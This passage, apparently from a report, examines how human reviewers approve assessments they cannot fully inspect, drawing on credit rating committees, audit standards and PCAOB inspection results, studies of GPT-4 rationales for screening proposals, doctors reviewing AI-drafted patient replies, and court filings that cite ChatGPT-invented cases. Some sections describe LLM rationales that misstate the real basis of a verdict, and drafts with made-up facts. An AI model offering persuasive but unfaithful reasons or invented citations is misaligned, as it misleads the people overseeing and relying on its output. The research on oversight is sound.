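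Payment alone did not inflate ratings everywhere. Companies also pay for ratings on their ordinary bonds, yet only 11.6% of corporate bonds by value had an AAA rating when issued between 1997 and 2007, compared with 84% of rated CDO notes. One reason is that a bank can redesign a CDO until it just passes the test, while a manufacturer can't easily rebuild itself to suit a rating. Another is that outsiders understand a manufacturer better. Griffin and Tang cite a theoretical paper by Sangiorgi and Spatt in which ratings become biased only in an opaque market. Griffin and Tang also found that the interest investors demanded on new CDO notes did not reflect the weaknesses that surveillance analysts would report within months. If investors could have checked the ratings, they might have demanded more interest, making lenient ratings less valuable to the banks.

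The objection does limit what the episode can show about AI assessments. These reviewers could partly inspect their model and had a reason to prefer one answer, so the episode does not test honest reviewers who cannot inspect a model. It is better evidence about reviewers whose employer profits from approval. A lender that pays its officers for each loan they grant would give them a similar reason to override "decline" more readily than "lend".

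### Where judgement may have helped

After the crisis, S&P proposed to put more emphasis on qualitative analysis, and Moody's also stressed its importance. Griffin and Tang thought this was the wrong direction. They wanted the agencies to publish more about their models' inputs and results so that outsiders could challenge them.

The case for judgement is stronger in ratings of ordinary companies. Analysts adjust a company's published accounts to make them more suitable for judging credit risk, and they consider matters that a ratio cannot capture, such as the quality of management. Much of this work adds facts or corrections that a formula lacks. Showing that it makes ratings more accurate would require comparing how well the adjusted and unadjusted ratings predict default. A study by Cheng and Neamtiu, cited by Griffin and Tang, found that bond ratings became more accurate and timely after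 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law on corporate reporting, but better models, better company accounts or more careful analysts could all have produced the improvement.

*Sovereign Ratings*, a study of 74 countries from 2003 to 2016, splits Moody's government debt ratings into the part that follows from its published method and the part that reflects the committee's judgement. That judgement was inconsistent across regions, income levels and periods. Bond yields, economic growth and the trend in debt were among the variables that best explained it, and a model could have used all three. Inconsistent judgement may still improve some ratings, but countries in similar positions cannot rely on similar treatment.

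Griffin and Nickerson (2020) examined structured finance, which includes CDOs, during the Covid-19 pandemic and argued that its risks were greater than ratings at the time suggested. Their paper was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and both researchers disclose that they consult on credit rating issues. Even if the ratings were too favorable, that alone would not show whether the models had underestimated the risks or the committees had declined to act on them.

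## How do financial auditors sign for estimates they did not produce?

Unlike the rating committees, which approved the output of their own firm's model, financial auditors sign for numbers produced by someone else's model. This puts them closer to the position of the loan officer. Suppose a company owns a bond that rarely trades. To value it for the annual accounts, the company subscribes to a pricing service, which sells prices for large numbers of securities and calculates many of them with its own models. The service prices the bond at 94 cents on the dollar. A partner at an audit firm must then sign an opinion on the accounts, even though the service might not reveal how its model works.

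Company accounts contain many estimates. A bank estimates how many of its loans will go bad, and a manufacturer estimates what its old stock is worth. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, adopted the current US standard for auditing estimates, *AS 2501*, in December 2018. *AS 2501* describes an accounting estimate as generally involving subjective assumptions and uncertain measurement. The PCAOB's project history, *Auditing Accounting Estimates, Including Fair Value Measurements*, acknowledges that auditors have found estimates hard to audit.

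Unlike the loan officer, an auditor also receives estimates from managers who often want a particular result, since a higher value for the bond can make the company look more profitable.

### Three ways to test an estimate

Under AS 2501, an auditor can test how the company made its estimate, make her own estimate, check the company's estimate against later events, or combine these approaches.

To test the company's process for making an estimate, the auditor examines its method, data and significant assumptions. The method must follow the accounting rules and suit the asset, and the data must be accurate and complete. An assumption may be significant because a small change in it moves the estimate a lot, because managers could easily manipulate it, or because nobody can observe the true value. The auditor compares these assumptions with market information, the company's past experience and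 the assumptions behind its other estimates.

An auditor who makes her own estimate is doing a form of re-performance. She may use her own method, data and assumptions, or borrow some of the company's after testing them. Her result can be a range. Suppose she values the bond at 90 to 93 cents on the dollar and the company values it at 94. She treats the one-cent difference between the company's value and the top of her range as a misstatement, which is $100,000 on bonds with a face value of $10 million. If her range had been 85 to 95, she would have found no misstatement. Because a wide range makes almost any number acceptable, the standard requires every value in the range to be reasonable and supported by evidence.

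Later events can show more directly whether the estimate was right. If the company sells the bond for 88 three weeks after its financial year ends, while the audit is still under way, the sale is good evidence that 94 was too high. It is weaker evidence if the borrower announced heavy losses in those three weeks. A longer gap makes it more likely that conditions have changed.

### What still works when the model is closed

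A closed model limits the first approach most. The auditor can still check the company's own data and whether the company used the price correctly, but she cannot test a method or an assumption she cannot see. She doesn't need access to the model to use a later sale as evidence, or to make an independent estimate if she can get the data. Under AS 2501, she should still understand how the company arrived at its figure before she chooses an approach, partly so that her own estimate takes account of the same relevant factors.

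The less market evidence there is for a pricing service's estimate, the more the auditor must find out about how the service produced it. She always considers the service's expertise, whether its method fits the accounting rules, and whether the company can influence it. If the service based its estimate on trades in similar bonds, she must also evaluate how it chose those trades. If there were no recent trades even in similar bonds, she must evaluate the valuation method and the inputs.

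The standard allows an auditor to obtain less information about each pricing service's method only when several services routinely price the same security, their prices are reasonably consistent, they generally use observable inputs, and that security or a very similar one has traded recently. Consistent prices are not enough without recent trades, because models can produce similar results by sharing a bad assumption, as the rating agencies' models of mortgage defaults did. A bank has less reason to rely on agreement between two vendors' credit scores for the same applicant than an auditor has to rely on agreement between two bond prices, because the bank has no equivalent of a recent trade to check the scores against.

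When a service prices similar securities in the same way, the auditor may evaluate the process once for the whole group. This is closer to auditing a system than to approving each price.

If the evidence is still insufficient, the auditor has to do more work or find another source, because she may not give a clean opinion without enough evidence. Listed companies need a clean opinion to meet the SEC's reporting rules, so they have a strong reason to get answers from their pricing services. A loan officer who wants to know how a credit score works has no comparable leverage over the vendor.

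### Checking the parts and missing the whole

Auditors do not always review an estimate critically, even when they can examine how it was made. *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous, 2015) reports interviews with experienced auditors about how they handle difficult estimates. The auditors tended to start from management's figure and verify its components one by one, rather than ask whether the whole estimate made sense. The researchers attributed this largely to institutional pressures on auditors.

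An auditor who checks each assumption separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose a company carries a business in its accounts at $160 million and must write it down if it is worth less. The company uses a simple valuation method, dividing next year's cash flow by the difference between the discount rate and the long-term growth rate. It assumes a cash flow of $10.5 million, a discount rate of 9% and growth of 3%, which gives a value of $175 million. The auditor would have chosen $10 million, 9.5% and 2.5%. She may regard each of the company's figures as defensible because none is far from her own. But her figures together give a value of about $143 million, which would require a write-off of about $17 million.

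AS 2501 requires auditors to judge assumptions both individually and in combination, but they may not always do so. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) warns that cognitive bias could lead auditors to anchor on management's estimates and give too much weight to evidence that confirms them. PCAOB inspectors found that one audit team had evaluated the assumptions behind an estimate only by reading the company's own memorandums. In guidance for smaller firms, the PCAOB reported that some auditors had not identified which assumptions were significant.

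These auditors could read the assumptions and ask managers about them. The Greek teachers also had everything they needed to work out the fair mark, but the marks they gave were still too close to the one they had seen.

### Good design and actual operation

Auditors check other people's reviews as well as the numbers. In a large listed company, a finance manager may approve every valuation before it enters the accounts, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether such controls work. She first assesses *design effectiveness*, which is whether the review would catch a serious error if a competent person carried it out as described. She then assesses *operating effectiveness*, which is whether such a person consistently carried it out that way.

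The loan officer's review may operate exactly as planned and still be badly designed. He cannot tell from a file how the missing credit limit distorted the score, however carefully he reads it.

PCAOB inspectors have criticised auditors for overlooking the same weakness. One team tested the design of a control without considering that the person who performed it had incomplete information, which affected her ability to prevent or detect a misstatement.

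Auditors need more than a signature as evidence that a manager carried out a review. Inspectors also faulted teams that had not examined what a manager did when she reviewed the assumptions behind a valuation. An auditor can ask the manager to explain her steps, inspect her notes and queries, or repeat the review for a few items.

A legal commentary on Mondaq applies this approach to promises that people will review AI outputs. It distinguishes between what a policy promises, the mechanism for keeping that promise, and the records showing that it was kept. The mechanism includes the reviewer's information, authority and time, so the control is weak if a reviewer can reject outputs but must clear several hundred by the end of the day, even though the policy is accurate. The article is an argument by analogy with auditing and has no data showing that organisations that follow it make fewer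 mistakes.

### What inspectors find

The PCAOB's inspectors check a sample of finished audits. In 2024 they visited 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits. They count an audit as seriously deficient if the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. In 2024, 39% of the inspected audits were seriously deficient, down from 46% in 2023.

Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that the combined rate for Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC fell to 8% in the 2025 results. The companies these four firms audit make up about 80% of US market capitalisation.

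| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The counts in Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* add up to 39 deficient audits out of 312 for the six firms in 2025, or 12.5%. The PCAOB inspects audits of brokerage firms under a separate programme, and it found faults in 66% of those it selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The 66% figure may include less serious faults.

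Insufficient testing of estimates accounts for a substantial share of the problems in deficient audits. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) reports this fault in two of PwC's six deficient audits, and its *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C.* (2026) reports it in five of BDO's ten. Across the 2023 to 2025 inspection years, the two firms had this fault in 33 of 79 deficient audits, or about 42%. Many of these audits also had other faults, and the share may differ at other firms.

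These rates show how often auditors signed without enough evidence, not how often company accounts were wrong. Inspectors have access to the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, but not to the company's underlying records or managers, so they often cannot tell whether a poorly supported number is wrong. In one of BDO's ten deficient audits, the company restated its accounts in connection with the inspection.

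Inspectors pick most files for their risk and concentrate on the difficult parts, so the rates are also not averages for all audits. In 2024, they expected to find serious deficiencies in about 37% of the audits picked for risk and about 19% of those picked at random.

### Better audits or gentler inspectors?

The fall to 8% is too large to attribute to chance, but it has more than one possible cause. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. Firms can also contest findings before publication, and the four firms' reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same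 date. The post estimates that the rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued.

The post calls this speculation because the process is confidential. The rate was also fairly low before, at 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The PCAOB cautions that results may not be comparable from year to year because it changes the mix of audits it inspects. A deficiency rate, like a log of overrides, can also fall simply because the checkers report fewer errors.

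The new board plans to focus inspections on each firm's system of quality control instead of faults in particular audits. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), its chair also wants to use the firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients, and says this could mean inspecting more audits. Examining the system could reveal causes of faults that individual audit files don't show. But if inspectors relied mainly on a firm's description of its own controls, they could miss controls that don't operate as designed.

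### Whether a second partner helps

Before an audit firm releases its opinion, a partner or someone of similar standing who has not worked on the audit must approve it. This *engagement quality review* covers the team's most important judgements and conclusions. The reviewer evaluates what the lead partner has already approved by discussing it with that partner and reading selected files, but does not repeat the audit.

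US standards require this review for audits of listed companies, so the deficient audits in the inspection figures should all have passed one. Reviewers therefore give the second signature to many poorly supported opinions. The review may still be useful, because inspectors never see the opinions that a reviewer stopped or sent back for more work.

Some of the evidence is discouraging. In 2024, the PCAOB decided whether firms had fixed the quality-control faults named in 101 earlier inspection reports. About a third had failed to fix at least one, most often in the engagement quality review.

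An outside inspector has an advantage over a second partner because she works for a different organisation and the firm cannot choose which files she opens. After an adverse finding, firms often do the missing work, which sometimes uncovers an error in the accounts. The PCAOB's staff credit the improvement in 2024 to changes at the firms, including closer supervision, more training and more work in person. But several of these changes happened at once, and the figures include no comparable group of uninspected firms. The Big Four's rate also rose from 12% to 26% between 2020 and 2022 despite annual inspections, so inspection alone does not guarantee good audits.

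### AI inside the audit firms

Auditors increasingly use automated tools in their own work, which adds another assessment for them to approve. In June 2025, the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, published a review of how the six largest UK firms certify such tools, some of which use AI. The firms had processes for approving a tool before audit teams could use it, but they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality.

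That makes EY's explanation of its 2025 results hard to assess. EY's AI may have helped, but the company also changed its training, methods and staffing during the same period, and inspection rates cannot separate the effects. Deloitte's rate fell to the same level, and Deloitte describes its approach as "human-led, AI-powered". A fair test would compare similar audits with and without a given tool.

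The PCAOB's 2024 findings describe some audit teams that used software to test whether a company's revenue moved in line with related figures, such as certain costs, but did not sufficiently check the data. In some instances, the teams noticed that part of the data had nothing to do with revenue but did not consider what this meant for the test. They carried on despite a visible sign that something was wrong with the input, whereas the loan officers who saw the factors behind a recommendation had a similar sign and did not carry on.

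### What AI reviewers can borrow

The test of design and operation can be applied to AI sign-off almost unchanged, because it covers the reviewer's working conditions and requires no access to the model. A bank can list the kinds of error its officers are supposed to catch and check whether their screens show enough information to reveal each kind. It can then have someone repeat a few reviews from the evidence and compare the results.

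Reviewers of AI assessments could in principle also make an independent estimate, but this takes time and expertise. An audit team can bring in a valuation specialist for a single difficult asset. A loan officer with a few minutes per application cannot build his own credit score, although he could form his own view of the file before looking at the model's score.

Later events can help check the model, but they usually come too late for the current case. Auditors sign weeks or months after the valuation date, so a sale or default may already have occurred, but the bank's results come much later, if at all.

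Compared with auditors, reviewers of closed models mainly lack the right to demand evidence and to withhold a clean opinion if none arrives. A loan officer can approve a model's score or override it, and both choices imply that he knows something about whether it is right. The bank could let him return a case as impossible to review, with a note of what was missing. Some applicants would wait longer, and the bank would have to pay someone to find the missing information, such as the credit limit on an applicant's other card.

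## Do a generative model's written reasons help the reviewer find its errors?

An auditor who cannot see inside a pricing model can still ask the pricing service how it arrived at a number. A reviewer can also ask a large language model (LLM), a model that generates text, to explain its assessment and get a fluent answer in seconds. If the loan officer's bank used an LLM to assess applications, the recommendation to decline might come with a paragraph of reasons: the applicant is using 90% of her available credit, has not been in her job long, and shows signs of financial strain. This *rationale* seems to give him the explanation that the score of 672 did not.

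### Where the reasons come from

An LLM writes both its verdict and its reasons one word or part of a word at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Reasons written after the verdict therefore cannot have influenced it. When the reasons come first, they influence the verdict because they are part of the text it continues, but they may still omit the deciding factor.

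In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen proposals for a competition. For each criterion, their prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and then a percentage for how likely the proposal was to meet it. The researchers counted anything below 75% as a failure, a cut-off they call somewhat arbitrary and set so that more than half of the proposals would fail. The prompt did not mention the cut-off, so if GPT-4 gave a proposal 70%, a screener could not learn from its rationale that the proposal had failed because of where the researchers set the cut-off.

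They also warn that the percentages are not true probabilities, and that rerunning the same prompt may produce a different percentage and different reasons. They consider a rationale to be a plausible narrative that fits the verdict, not insight into how the model works.

A bank could test whether an applicant's address affects the model's recommendation by deleting it from the file, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the model several times on both versions. If the recommendation regularly changed from "decline" to "lend", the address mattered, even if no rationale had mentioned it. The loan officer cannot do this because he has only one file and one rationale. Because of how LLMs generate text, a rationale can misdescribe what drove the verdict, but the bank would have to run tests to find out how often that happens.

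### An experiment with 228 screeners

The competition was the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, run by MIT Solve, an organisation within the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social ventures. Lane and colleagues randomly selected 48 of the 531 submissions. The 228 screeners were 156 students and 72 MIT Solve staff, judges and affiliates. They made 3,002 decisions about whether to pass a proposal to the next round, with a two-and-a-half-minute countdown for each.

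A proposal had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's staff considered three objective: the venture had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge and depended on technology. They considered the other two subjective: the application was complete and understandable, and it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions. Screeners saw either no recommendation, GPT-4's verdict on each criterion without reasons, or that verdict with a rationale of about 200 words. Even without a recommendation, screeners could apparently open an AI-written summary of the proposal, so they may not have worked entirely without AI.

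GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 proposals (42%), while screeners who saw no recommendation passed proposals 68% of the time. The table shows how often screeners reached the same decision as GPT-4.

| GPT-4's verdict | No recommendation | Verdict only | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail, objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail, subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
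| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the reviewers' shift towards GPT-4's judgement came from seeing its verdict alone. Adding reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 failed a proposal on a subjective criterion. In those cases, the reasons raised agreement by another 12 percentage points, a result based on about a thousand decisions but only 17 proposals. The MIT Solve experts followed these rejections about as readily as the students did.

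Screeners who received reasons took no longer to decide than those who did not, so the time they spent reading the reasons probably reduced the time they spent on the proposal.

### What the mouse clicks show

The researchers also recorded mouse clicks for 1,959 of the decisions, as a rough measure of how closely screeners engaged with a proposal. They report that when GPT-4 failed a proposal on an objective criterion and gave reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it. This would suggest that reasons help people who look closely to find mistakes.

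Their regression supports only the weaker claim that the reasons reduced a general tendency for screeners who clicked more to reject more. Among screeners who saw no recommendation, clicking 2.7 times as much was associated with a 39-point lower chance of passing one of these proposals, compared with an 11-point lower chance among those who saw the verdict with reasons. Screeners in this second group who clicked more were therefore still slightly less likely to override GPT-4. Part of the tendency may be mechanical, because a screener who rejected a proposal also had to select the criterion it had failed.

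The researchers suggest that, for rejections on subjective criteria, screeners who saw only the verdict searched the proposal for the reason, while those who had a rationale felt less need to. This is plausible, but the screeners chose how much to click, and those who clicked a lot may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Whether the decisions got better

Agreeing with GPT-4 more often improves screening only if GPT-4 was right, and no one can look up whether a health venture proposal should have passed. Lane and colleagues therefore asked MIT Solve judges to rate the proposals. Each judge rated six randomly chosen proposals on four qualities, and the researchers averaged the ratings. If the screening was good, the proposals that screeners passed should have much higher ratings than those they rejected.

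| Quality | Gap with no recommendation | Gap with verdict only | Gap with verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of AI help widened the gap on all four qualities, although the gain in impact for screeners who had reasons could be due to chance. According to the 2024 paper, screeners with bare verdicts also did better than those with reasons. But its analysis compares each AI group only with the unaided screeners, and the differences between the two AI groups are small and not all in the same direction. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4's verdicts helped and its reasons added no measurable benefit.

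A later version draws that conclusion. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that both AI conditions outperformed unaided screening, and that reasons increased compliance without improving quality over bare verdicts. Boussioux also credits AI with better screening, with or without explanations, in an interview for Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*

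According to the 2025 paper, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, which probably means 19 percentage points. In the 2024 figures, agreement rose from 54% to 73% when screeners saw only the verdict, an increase of 19 points, or about 35% in relative terms.

In a more recent account, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports that the researchers now find that bare verdicts improved decisions but verdicts with reasons did not. They compared the screeners' decisions with those of an expert panel and found that reasons led screeners to reject substantially more proposals that the panel would have advanced. Wright quotes their explanation that the rationales worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The versions therefore differ on whether a verdict with reasons is better than no AI at all, which may be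 because the researchers switched from average ratings to a panel's decisions as the standard of comparison. Reasons did not make the screeners more accurate than the verdict alone in any version.

Both benchmarks are other people's opinions, and nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed. The 2024 analysis also compares groups of screeners only with one another. It shows that GPT-4's verdicts helped the screeners, but not that their review led to better decisions than using those verdicts without review.

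### When the AI is wrong and explains itself well

Testing whether reasons help people catch errors requires cases with known answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a large experiment on classification tasks in which researchers varied how persuasive the LLM's explanations were. However persuasive they were, the explanations made no meaningful difference to people's accuracy compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. Average accuracy can hide this harm, because a convincing explanation also stops some people from overriding a correct prediction.

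*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin lesions from images. Some saw only the AI's diagnosis, and others also saw an LLM's explanation. When the AI was right, the explanation raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the diagnosis alone did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanation and by 14.6% without it.

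If an AI is right nine times in ten, these explanations would still help lay people on average. But a reviewer's main job is to catch the AI's errors, and when the AI was wrong, the explanations made people's judgments worse. They also often made people more confident in the wrong answer.

The physicians were harder to mislead. AI help improved their overall accuracy by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone and by 17.7% with an explanation added, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which is useful because a doctor who recognizes that she may be wrong can ask for a second opinion.

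The explanations often cited features that were ambiguous or hard to see in the image. A physician can look at the lesion and judge whether a cited feature is there and whether it matters, but a lay person does not know what to look for. The explanation can therefore persuade lay readers even though they cannot check it.

### What an explanation could add

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of value an explanation can have. Its *theoretic value* is the most it could improve a decision. Its *human-complementary value* is its potential to supply relevant information that people's own judgements lack. Its *behavioral value* is its actual effect on their decisions. For example, a note that the vendor's model substitutes the highest balance for a missing credit limit would have high human-complementary value for the loan officer, who does not know this rule,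 but no behavioral value if he never read it.

A related blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, explains that many explanations add little because the most common kind is a function of only the case (*x*) and the model's prediction (*ŷ*), which the reader usually has already. A perfect reader who had both would learn nothing more from such an explanation, so it can help a real reader only by drawing attention to something in the case that they would otherwise have missed or misunderstood. Other kinds may give the reader new information about the case, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

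An LLM's rationale can also add general knowledge from the model's training, such as a rule on how companies report emissions. That would have helped the online workers who checked emissions figures without knowing such rules. But an LLM can invent a rule, so a reviewer who doesn't know the subject needs some way to look it up.

### Reasons a reviewer can check

The officer can check only some of the statements in the loan rationale. He can compare the claim that the applicant is using 90% of her credit with her credit report, where he will find that the limit is missing. He can't look up whether she "shows signs of financial strain," so he can only judge whether the claim is convincing, and an LLM's fluency makes him more likely to think it is.

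Reasons of the first kind are most useful when checking them is much easier than doing the task. Working out whether 391 is prime takes some effort, but anyone told that it equals 17 × 23 can quickly confirm that it is not, however the model found those factors. Similarly, a rationale that misdescribes how the model reached its verdict may still help the officer find an error if it points him to a fact he can verify.

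An accurate description of the model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for catching errors. The bail judges had an accurate description, and most still did worse than the algorithm. Accuracy matters more when someone passes the reasons on. If the bank tells the applicant that it refused her because of her short job history, when the real reason was the credit percentage, she will try to fix the wrong problem.

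Lu's lending experiment is still the best evidence that reasons can help. Officers who saw the main factors behind a recommendation could spot contradictions and check them. But those factors came from the algorithm, and an LLM may write a tidier explanation that hides the contradictions.

The MIT Solve results fit the same distinction. Screeners can check a claim that a venture has no working prototype, because the application form states how many people it already serves. They can't use the form to settle whether a proposal deserves a reviewer's time, and adding reasons increased compliance on this kind of criterion. The results don't prove that checkability made the difference, because the researchers did not vary how checkable the reasons were. Agreement on objective rejections had also already reached 82% with the verdict alone, which left less room for reasons to raise it.

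Checkable reasons could also make checking worthwhile at lower error rates. The officer who minded an undetected error as much as losing $500 would make a $1 check only if the model was wrong in at least 0.4% of cases. If the rationale named the relevant line of the credit report and cut the cost of a check to 20 cents, she would check if the model was wrong in at least 0.08% of cases.

That assumes the quicker check catches half of the errors, as the slower one did. An officer who looks up only the facts in the rationale will miss errors caused by what it omits. Suppose the rationale correctly cites two late payments and a recent change of job but leaves out a loan that the applicant has just paid off. The officer confirms both facts and signs with more confidence than before. If such checks caught only 10% of errors, the threshold would return to 0.4%, and each round of checking would correct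 a fifth as many errors as the slower check did.

A checkable reason also doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't make full use of it, as many of the Greek teachers didn't. In the MIT Solve experiment, a screener had two and a half minutes for a proposal and up to five rationales of about 200 words each. Five rationales alone would take about four minutes to read at an ordinary speed.

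## How often do people catch errors in drafts written by generative models?

Generative models are often used to draft text, such as a reply to a patient, a legal filing, a referee's report or a piece of software. The draft itself is the assessment, with no separate verdict, and a person reads it, perhaps edits it, and then signs or sends it. Such a draft can be wrong in many places. If a draft contains 20 statements and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is an 18% chance of at least one error.

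The reviewer can also repair one sentence of a draft and keep the rest, rather than only approve or override the whole. But to correct an error she has to write something better, whereas on a yes-or-no question noticing the error is enough.

### How errors hide in prose

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that one calf has been swollen since a long flight, and the model drafts a reply advising her to rest, raise the leg and call if it is no better in a week. Each sentence would be sensible advice for a strained muscle, but a swollen calf after a flight can also mean a blood clot, and the draft does not ask whether she is short of breath. The doctor could read every line carefully without finding anything false, and a fluent page looks complete in a way that a score of 672 does not. To notice the omission, the doctor has to think about what she would have written and compare that with the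 draft, which is a small-scale version of the auditors' re-performance.

The draft might also say that the patient's last clotting test was normal when the patient never had one. A language model builds its text from likely continuations, so an invented fact tends to look just like a true one, with the name of a real test and a plausible date. The doctor will therefore find the error only if she checks the patient's record.

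Now suppose she softens the greeting, cuts two sentences and makes the advice on rest clearer. The log will show that she changed a quarter of the draft, but both errors are still there. Unlike a change to a score, an edit to a draft may affect only its style and leave the assessment as it was. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that researchers commonly track clinicians' changes by message length and edit distance, which is the amount of text that differs between two versions. Neither measure distinguishes corrections, such as a changed dose, from changes in tone.

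### Doctors' replies to patients

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues measured how often doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors had removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

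On average, the 20 doctors missed the errors in 66.6% of the wrong drafts. Only one doctor dealt with all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply containing an error, as Medical Economics also reports. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and the average was barely higher, so no error can have been much easier to catch than the others. Even so, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

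These doctors knew that no patient would act on what they sent, which may have made them less careful. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, and doctors may be less alert to errors if they are much rarer in practice. The summary gives no false override rate, so it is unclear whether the doctors' edits also introduced mistakes into the 14 sound drafts.

The study also had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, and doctors make mistakes without AI too. If reviewers correct a third of the wrong drafts and introduce no new errors, two-thirds of the wrong drafts reach patients. AI drafting then produces fewer wrong replies than unaided writing only if the drafts are wrong less than 1.5 times as often as doctors' own replies. Biro and colleagues' experiment provides the detection rate for this comparison, but not how often AI drafts or doctors' own replies are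 wrong.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals rated ten replies written by GPT-3.5 and ten written by doctors. The AI's replies scored significantly higher for empathy and readability, but the two sets of replies did not differ significantly in accuracy. With only 20 replies, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It does show that a draft can read better than a doctor's reply without being measurably more accurate, so reviewers should not treat good writing as evidence of accuracy.

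In hospitals, doctors can also ignore a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examines the audit logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so many drafts may have gone unused because the message needed no reply rather than because reviewers were demanding. Clinicians who pick the drafts they like may also review better drafts than the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation did, so the share of errors that reaches real patients could be lower than the simulation suggests.

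AI drafts of replies to real patient messages also contain omissions. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and measured how closely AI-written replies matched what physicians would write. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that the AI's drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) adds that physicians may spend longer editing such a draft than writing their own reply. The comparison shows how much there is to correct but not how much doctors actually correct, and a draft can differ from a doctor's reply without being wrong.

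If editing a draft properly takes longer than writing a reply, a doctor who saves time may be saving it by checking less. The scoping review found that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts had reduced their burden. When a study reports only minutes saved, readers cannot tell whether doctors reviewed the drafts efficiently or superficially.

### Court filings with invented cases

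Invented citations should be among the easiest errors to catch, because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes. But in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal case in New York, a lawyer signed a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. A colleague at his firm had done the research, and the lawyer who signed had read the filing for style without looking up the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

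Large firms make the same mistake. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, apologised for a court filing with invented citations.

These cases show that a signature from a qualified person with professional duties and a reputation to lose does not guarantee that anyone has checked the text. How often lawyers fail to check is unknown, because nobody counts the invented citations that lawyers remove before filing, or the filings whose errors neither the court nor the other side notices. A false description of a real case is harder to spot than a case that does not exist, so invented cases probably make up a larger share of known errors than of all errors.

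### Teams checking published research

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers in 103 teams to human-only, AI-assisted or AI-led work at seven events between February and November 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results of a published social science study from the original data and code, look for coding errors, and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up.

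Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the article or look at the code or data themselves. They were therefore in much the same position as a reviewer who sees only a model's account of the evidence.

| Result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
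| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
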